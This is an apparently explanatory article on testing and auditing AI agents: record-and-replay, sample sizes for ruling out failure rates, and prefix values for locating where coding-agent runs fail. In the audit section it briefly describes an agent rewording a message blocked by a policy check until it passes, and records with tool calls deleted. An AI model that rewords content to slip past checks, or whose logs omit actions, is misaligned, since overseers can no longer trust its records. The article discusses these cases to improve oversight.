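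Chawla and Koul also simulated the model calls with deterministic functions. They ran each full replay 20 times and got identical results without calling a model. This shows that Chronicle retrieves its records correctly and that the code between the calls is deterministic, but not how well Chronicle works with a live provider. In a separate timing test with a small real model, recording made no detectable difference to calls that took about three seconds.

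Chronicle raises an error if the new code makes a stubbed call more or fewer times than the original did, but it can miss a change in the order of calls. Random or time-dependent code that the developer forgot to mark runs live without a warning. A live tool can have real effects, so a developer testing the share sale has to connect the tool to a simulated market.

### Why a recording can't predict the model's next answer

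A replay returns the recorded output even if the model would now produce something else. This makes it a good test of the parser, the tools and other surrounding code, but not of the prompt or the model. If a developer adds an instruction to refund items worth less than 100 dollars instead of replacing them, a replay of the lamp case still orders a new lamp, because that is the recorded choice. The test therefore can't show whether the new instruction works.

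The recorded output y is a draw from P(y | c), where c is the original context. After the context changes to c′, the developer needs to know about P(y | c′), and the record contains no draws from that distribution. Every later step has the same problem, because its context contains the earlier outputs and tool results. If the model would now issue a refund instead of ordering a lamp, the steps recorded after the lamp order follow from an action it would no longer take.

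Software may not report this mismatch. During a replay, Temporal compares an Activity's type and ID with the history but doesn't compare its arguments, so a model call with a changed prompt receives the old answer without an error. This helps recovery because a small prompt edit doesn't interrupt agents that are already running. For testing, a developer can save a hash of each context and, if the hash changes, make the test fail or mark the later records as invalid.

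Recovery can also mix two prompts in one run. If the developer adds the refund instruction while the lamp case is in progress, Temporal keeps the completed steps and uses the new instruction for the remaining ones. The model might then refund a customer whose lamp is already on its way. For a policy change like this, it may be safer to let existing cases finish under the old instructions.

Changing a tool can also invalidate later records. In the share sale, the model's second output was based on the original tool's report of a completed sale. Once the new limit blocks the sale, that recorded output no longer matches the tool's result. The developer can stop the replay at the tool or call the model again. Chawla and Koul ran the second call live in their cut-point tests, but their model was simulated, so its answers did not vary.

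Even if nothing has changed, a record contains only one draw from each context. If the support agent issues a wrong refund in 5% of draws and a developer records one of those cases, every replay will contain the wrong refund, and twenty replays are still one observation of the model's behaviour. To estimate the 5% rate, the developer has to restore the context from just before the refund and sample the model's next output many times.

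## Debugging and measuring an agent that does not repeat itself

Suppose the support agent issues a wrong refund in 5% of runs. A developer adds an instruction to the prompt, reruns the same case, and gets a correct refund. That run is almost no evidence of a fix, because the old prompt would have produced a correct refund 95% of the time. Even if the new instruction had no effect, 20 runs in a row would all be correct 36% of the time.

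### How many clean runs rule out a failure

If the agent fails with probability q on each run, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of q or more at 95% confidence, the developer needs enough clean runs to bring that probability down to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

The inequality reverses in the second line because ln(1 − q) is negative.

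| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small rates, 3 / q is a good approximation. The result is only an upper limit on the failure rate. An agent that fails on 0.5% of runs still has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

If a failure occurs, the developer can't simply restart the count, because an agent with a 1% failure rate will eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row if someone keeps trying. A developer who wants to allow for one failure should plan 473 runs from the start, since at most one failure in 473 also rules out a rate of 1%.

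The formula assumes the runs are independent and that q stays the same. SGLang's deterministic mode breaks the first assumption if every run uses its default seed. Runs can also affect each other if they share an environment. For example, a lamp order left over from the first run might show the agent in the second run what to do.

The failure rate can change if the provider updates the model. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent model update. Clean runs from last month may therefore be weak evidence of how the agent behaves today. Runs of a single case are also weak evidence of how it handles other cases, so a developer who wants to know the failure rate across all customers has to sample many different disputes.

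Starting from a saved prefix can greatly reduce the number of samples a test needs. Suppose the agent reaches the refund decision in only one run in ten, and gets it wrong in 5% of those runs. The failure rate for whole runs is then 0.5%, which takes 598 clean runs to rule out. If the developer restores the context from just before the decision, 59 clean draws can rule out the 5% rate at that step. These draws don't test whether the new instruction has changed the earlier steps, so some complete runs are still needed.

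### Testing for a drop in the success rate

Most agents fail too often to pass a test that demands zero failures. After changing the prompt, tools or model, a developer usually wants to know whether the agent succeeds less often than before. Bhardwaj proposes that a test for such a drop return a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

Suppose the old version succeeds 90% of the time, and the new one succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, which is also 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the new version's success rate extends from about 70% to 97%. The new version could be as good as the old one or much worse, so the verdict is inconclusive and the developer needs more runs.

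Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. By a standard formula, this is about right if the developer already knows that the old version succeeds 90% of the time. If the developer has to measure both versions, each needs about 215 runs.

Running each of 50 scenarios 100 times takes 5,000 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a frontier model costs $5–15, which comes to $25,000–75,000 for the whole suite. Simple agents cost far less. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 experimental runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each. Bhardwaj also tried a sequential test, which is applied after each run and ends the testing once the evidence is strong enough, and this reduced the number of runs by 78%.

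### Finding the step where a run was lost

A developer can't tell from a failure rate which step to fix. The agent may have gone wrong long before the first visible error in the trajectory, such as a rejected payment or a failed test.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure the agent's chances at each step instead. They restore the agent and its environment to the state after step t, let the agent continue many times, and count the successes. This estimates the prefix value

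V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ, B − t steps left)

where hₜ is the history up to step t and B is the maximum number of steps in a run. The value at the start is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task. The value at the end of a failed run is zero. In between, the drop V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ) shows how much step t reduced the chance of success.

Suppose a customer ordered two lamps separately, and the older one arrived broken. The support agent tries to refund the wrong order and fails. The developer restores each prefix of the agent's transcript and samples 40 continuations from it.

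| Step | What the agent did | Successes in 40 continuations | Prefix value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 28 | 0.70 |
| 1 | Read the complaint | 28 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Listed the customer's orders | 30 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Opened the newer order | 6 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Requested a refund for that order | 4 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Read the payment service's error message | 2 | 0.05 |
| 6 | Told the customer no refund was possible | 0 | 0 |

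The first visible error is the message at step 5, but by then the agent had only a 10% chance of success. The large drop came at step 3, when it opened the wrong order. Opening an order is harmless in itself, and the log shows no error there. It mattered because the agent then treated that order as the one in the complaint. The developer should look for a way to help the agent match the complaint to the right order, such as showing delivery dates in the order list.

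The small differences in the table mean little. With K continuations, the standard error of a prefix value is

√(V(1 − V) / K)

which is about 0.07 for a value of 0.75 and 40 continuations. The apparent improvement at step 2 is smaller than that.

### Where coding agents lost their tasks

Shen and colleagues applied this method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, at a temperature of 0.7 with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted each task eight times and solved 77 tasks every time, but never solved 28. For the detailed study, they chose failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved two to six times. On a task that the agent never solves, the prefix value is near zero from the start and can't fall much.

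The researchers studied 47 failed trajectories. In each, they ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to the 50th and every tenth step after that. Wherever the value fell sharply, they tested the steps in between to locate the drop more precisely, then ran up to 32 continuations on each side of it. This took an average of 331 continuations per trajectory, or 15,576 in total.

They also gave the trajectories to four OpenAI models acting as judges and asked each to identify the earliest mistake. The judges named a step 162 times. In 107 cases (66%), the measured success probability did not drop at that step. It fell by 0.2 or more in only nine of the 162. The newest judges also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

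In one run, the agent had to fix the spacing of subfigures in the plotting library Matplotlib. After step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6, it searched for a different part of the code, which it wrongly believed controlled the spacing, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. The first visible failure came at step 31. Three of the four judges blamed step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth blamed a passing test run at step 49.

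The true probability may have fallen at some of the steps counted in the 66%, because Shen and colleagues used as few as 16 continuations on each side. With that many, a real fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would show up as no drop about a third of the time. Large drops are much harder to miss, so the results better support the conclusion that the judges rarely pointed to a large drop. People may not do much better. A human annotator labelled some of the same trajectories, and the value did not drop at five of the ten steps tested.

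A judge can also correctly identify a mistake that causes little or no drop, because prefix value compares each action with what the agent usually does next. If the support agent misreads the refund policy in 95% of runs and always fails when it does, its chance of success before the misreading is already 5% or less. The misreading can't lower that chance by more than 5 percentage points, even though it is the fault the developer needs to fix. Prefix values are therefore better at finding a rare mistake than one that makes most runs fail.

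In 30 of the 47 trajectories, the agent's chances declined over several steps and no single step accounted for half of the loss, so there was no single mistake to find. In a simulation, even with about 276 continuations, the method identified the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time.

The point of no return is easier to establish. Shen and colleagues define it as the first step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, at 95% confidence. The formula for clean runs also works for failures, so if 24 continuations all fail, we can rule out a success rate above about 12%. All 47 trajectories had such a point, typically six steps after the largest drop.

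### When to start over

An agent that has lost most of its chance of success may do better to abandon the run and start the task again. Shen and colleagues compare the value of continuing, V(hₜ), with R(B − t), the probability that a fresh run succeeds within the steps that remain. They define the restart point as the first step where

R(B − t) − V(hₜ) ≥ 0.10

In the two-lamp example, a fresh run succeeds about 70% of the time if enough steps remain, and the value after step 3 is 0.15. The restart point is therefore step 3, two steps before the error message.

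Shen and colleagues calculated from the measured values that restarting at this point would raise the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, assuming the program never restarts a run that was going to succeed. Restarting at the step a judge identified as the cause of failure would have lowered the success rate by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge. Some judges picked steps so late that a fresh run had little time left, and using the newest judges would have meant abandoning many successful runs.

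They then ran 240 real restarts on the 30 trajectories that had a restart point. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, below the predicted 45% but above the estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of the 30 trajectories, however, the restart point was step 0, where continuing and restarting are the same, so any real benefit must come from the other 17.

The judges' results were similar for a smaller agent using Qwen3.5-9B. The value did not drop at 63% of the steps the judges blamed. The calculated gain from restarting was only 0.05, because this agent solved 34% of its runs and seldom finished quickly.

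These gains don't include the cost of finding the restart point. At $5–15 for a complete run, 331 continuations with a frontier model would cost up to about $1,700–5,000, or less because each continuation covers only the rest of a run. The judges in this study cost $53 altogether. An operator who can afford 331 continuations to rescue one run would do better to restart the task a few times and keep a run that passes the tests. The measurements are more useful for studying why an agent fails, or for training a cheaper program to predict when a run is failing.

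Leaving out the extra continuations that confirm the largest drop reduces the number of continuations per trajectory from about 276 to 147. In the simulation, this version found the exact step only 16% of the time, but it may be enough for a developer who just needs to know which part of a run to examine.

### Runs that could not be reconstructed

Shen and colleagues restored an environment by starting a fresh copy of the software and rerunning the recorded commands. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the original record. They ignored differences in values such as times and temporary file names, and discarded the trajectory if anything else differed.

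This excluded 24 of the 94 trajectories they tried to reconstruct (26%), including 17 of the 64 failed runs they chose for the study. Those 64 include six replacements for runs they could not restore. Typical causes were random tokens in a command's output and data structures that list their contents in a different order each time. They could restore 90% of the runs that had reached the 100-step limit, but only 60% of the longer runs among those that ended before it.

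These were favourable conditions, since each agent worked in a sealed container with no network. The support agent uses a payment service, a mail server and a stock system that other people are changing at the same time. A developer can restore the agent's context from a log but can't restore the real stock system to its state last Tuesday. Continuing the run many times would require simulated services, and the results would depend on how closely they match the real ones.

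### Three kinds of reproducibility

Developers use "reproducible" for three different properties. The strictest is that running the model again produces byte-identical output. The second is that a recorded run can be replayed from stored outputs without calling the model. The third is that a new set of runs succeeds at the same rate as the last, within error, although the individual runs differ.

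| Purpose | What has to be reproducible | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Incident review | The recorded run | The reviewer needs to see what the agent actually did |
| Regression testing | The success rate | A changed prompt or model should produce different text |
| Scientific comparison | The success rate, with its margin of error | One run may have been lucky |
| Audit | The recorded run, complete and protected from editing | The auditor has to judge the original actions |

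An incident reviewer starts with the recorded run and can then resample from its prefixes to estimate how likely the failure was. In regression testing, a recorded run is also useful for checking the parser and tools, as in Chronicle's replays. For scientific comparison, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs per agent.

None of these purposes requires the model to reproduce its output exactly, though it would help. An incident reviewer who can reproduce the wrong refund exactly can change one sentence of the prompt and see whether the refund changes. One comparison, however, shows the effect for only one random seed.

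The software around the model often needs to produce the same bytes on every run. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes an experiment that records an agent's proposed actions once, then passes them through a control program under different rules and budgets. If the control program were random, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a different result came from the rules or from chance. The paper therefore requires the control program to produce identical bytes and rejects agreement "in distribution" as too weak.

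### Agreement between repeated runs

A company may want to show that its agent treats the same case consistently, but the measured consistency depends on what the evaluator compares. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) shows this with invented financial cases, such as a trade recorded with a negative price, each run several times. On one set of 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

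The number of runs matters too. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, k runs all agree with probability

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each independent run, the chance that it succeeds every time is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A company could therefore make an agent look more consistent by running it fewer times.

Newer models show the same gap between decisions and actions. Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases. On average, 94–95% of runs reached the most common decision for the case, but only 45–52% matched the most common sequence of tool calls, inputs and results. With three runs per case, the lowest possible value for either percentage is 33%.

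Some of these differences are trivial, such as a reworded reason for escalating a case, but others change the evidence the agent has. In one case, Sonnet 5 looked up past fixes in all three runs. It used a different search term in the first run and found nothing, while the search in the other two returned a record of 50 earlier cases. All three runs escalated the case to a human, so comparing only the decisions would not show that the first run had no precedent to rely on.

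### What an audit needs

An auditor has to establish what the agent did at the time, so running the agent again can't replace the record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that an auditor must be able to answer from the record: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If one necessary field is missing, the auditor may be unable to decide whether the agent broke a rule, even if the log contains many other events.

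Logs often omit retries. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval for the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or reworded a forbidden message until it passed. Each attempt therefore needs its own entry, including any rejected output and why it was rejected.

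*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans it rejected. Customers of hosted models can't fully follow this advice, because providers hide most of the reasoning.

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how the systems functioned, but it does not require a system to produce the same output twice. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that high-risk uses include credit assessment and employment, and that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into certain regulated products apply from August 2, 2028.

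FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, excludes generative and agentic AI, but the regulators plan to request information on how banks use them.

Consistent records can still be incomplete. In another test in *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly, because the same calls were missing from each. Checking for every mandatory tool call caught only half of the altered records. Comparing them with a separate log, written as each tool finished, caught them all. The support agent's developer could similarly compare the agent's log of refunds with the payment service's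 log.

An auditor also has to be able to find the evidence. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test in which a language model audited 44 runs of an agent system that develops trading strategies, and could look up only a limited number of items.

| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
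| The same files without that organisation | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The replay reran the validation and market tests but used the model's saved proposal instead of requesting a new one. An auditor with more time might have found more in the unorganised files, but could not have recovered intermediate results that the system never saved.
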